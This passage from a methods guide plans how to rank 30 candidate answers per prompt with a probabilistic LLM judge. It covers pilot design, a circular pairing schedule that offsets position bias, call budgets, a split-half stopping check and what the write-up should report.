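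Bayesian models give a distribution over ranks for each item. In one simulation by Jayasinghe and colleagues, two of five items had true abilities of 66 and 65. After 50 comparisons, the model spread each item's probability over several ranks, close to the distribution that the true abilities imply. The best way to choose pairs may depend on whether the evaluation needs a ranking or rank distributions. At the highest noise level, the rule based on separation gave the more accurate ranking, while the entropy rule gave the more accurate rank distributions.

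### A plan for 30 candidates

Suppose a team has 100 prompts with 30 answers each and wants to rank the answers to each prompt using a judge that returns probabilities. Thirty answers form 435 pairs, so at two calls per pair, the full comparison takes 870 calls per prompt and 87,000 in total. If the team had only one prompt, it should run all 870 calls, which would take under 15 minutes at one second each.

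Before the first call, the team writes down the judge's version, the prompt, the scoring method and the target, which here is a correlation of 0.9 with the judge's full ranking. It also decides when to check the results and sets a maximum budget.

The pilot is a full comparison, in both orders, for ten randomly chosen prompts. It shows the efficiency curve for this judge and task, so the team doesn't have to rely on one from a paper. The team uses five of the prompts to choose the number of comparisons and the other five to test that choice. People also judge 20 random pairs from each prompt. If the judge agrees with them on 70% of these 200 pairs, the standard error is about three percentage points. If agreement is close to 50%, the team needs a different judge or judging prompt, because more comparisons won't help. The pilot also shows whether circular preferences are common.

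Suppose the pilot suggests that ten opponents per answer are enough, with each pair judged in only one order. For each remaining prompt, the team arranges the 30 answers in a random circle. It then pairs each answer with the five that sit 1, 3, 7, 11 and 14 places clockwise from it, and shows that answer first in those five comparisons. This gives 150 different pairs. Every answer meets ten others and comes first in half of its comparisons, so position bias largely cancels. The schedule is fixed in advance, so all calls can run in parallel.

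| Stage | Calls per prompt | Prompts | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, all pairs in both orders | 870 | 10 | 8,700 |
| Main run, ten opponents per answer | 150 | 90 | 13,500 |
| Extension if needed, six more opponents | 90 | 90 | 8,100 |

The total is 22,200 calls without the extension and 30,300 with it, or 26% and 35% of the full comparison. The pilot is a large part of the total, and its share would shrink with more prompts.

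For the stopping check, the team splits each prompt's 150 comparisons into random halves and averages the correlation between them over the 90 prompts. Under the simple formula, this average must reach 0.68, but the requirement falls to about 0.55 after allowing for the 150 pairs being a third of the full set. The team can confirm this number in the pilot, where it knows both the agreement between halves and the correlation with the full ranking. It should base the decision on the average over prompts, because the correlation for a single prompt has a standard error of around 0.13.

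If the average falls short, the team runs the extension, in which each answer is also compared with the answers 2, 5 and 9 places further round and is shown first each time. The team then repeats the check, using the pilot's value for 16 opponents, and stops whatever the result.

The write-up should include:

- the number of candidates, the comparisons per candidate, and the total calls and tokens, with the pilot and any failed or repeated calls included
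- whether the judge saw each pair in one order or both, and how the team corrected for position bias
- the correlation with the full ranking on the five test prompts, and separately the judge's agreement with people
- the agreement between halves and the rank intervals for the main run
- whether the evaluation stopped because it passed the check or because it reached the largest budget
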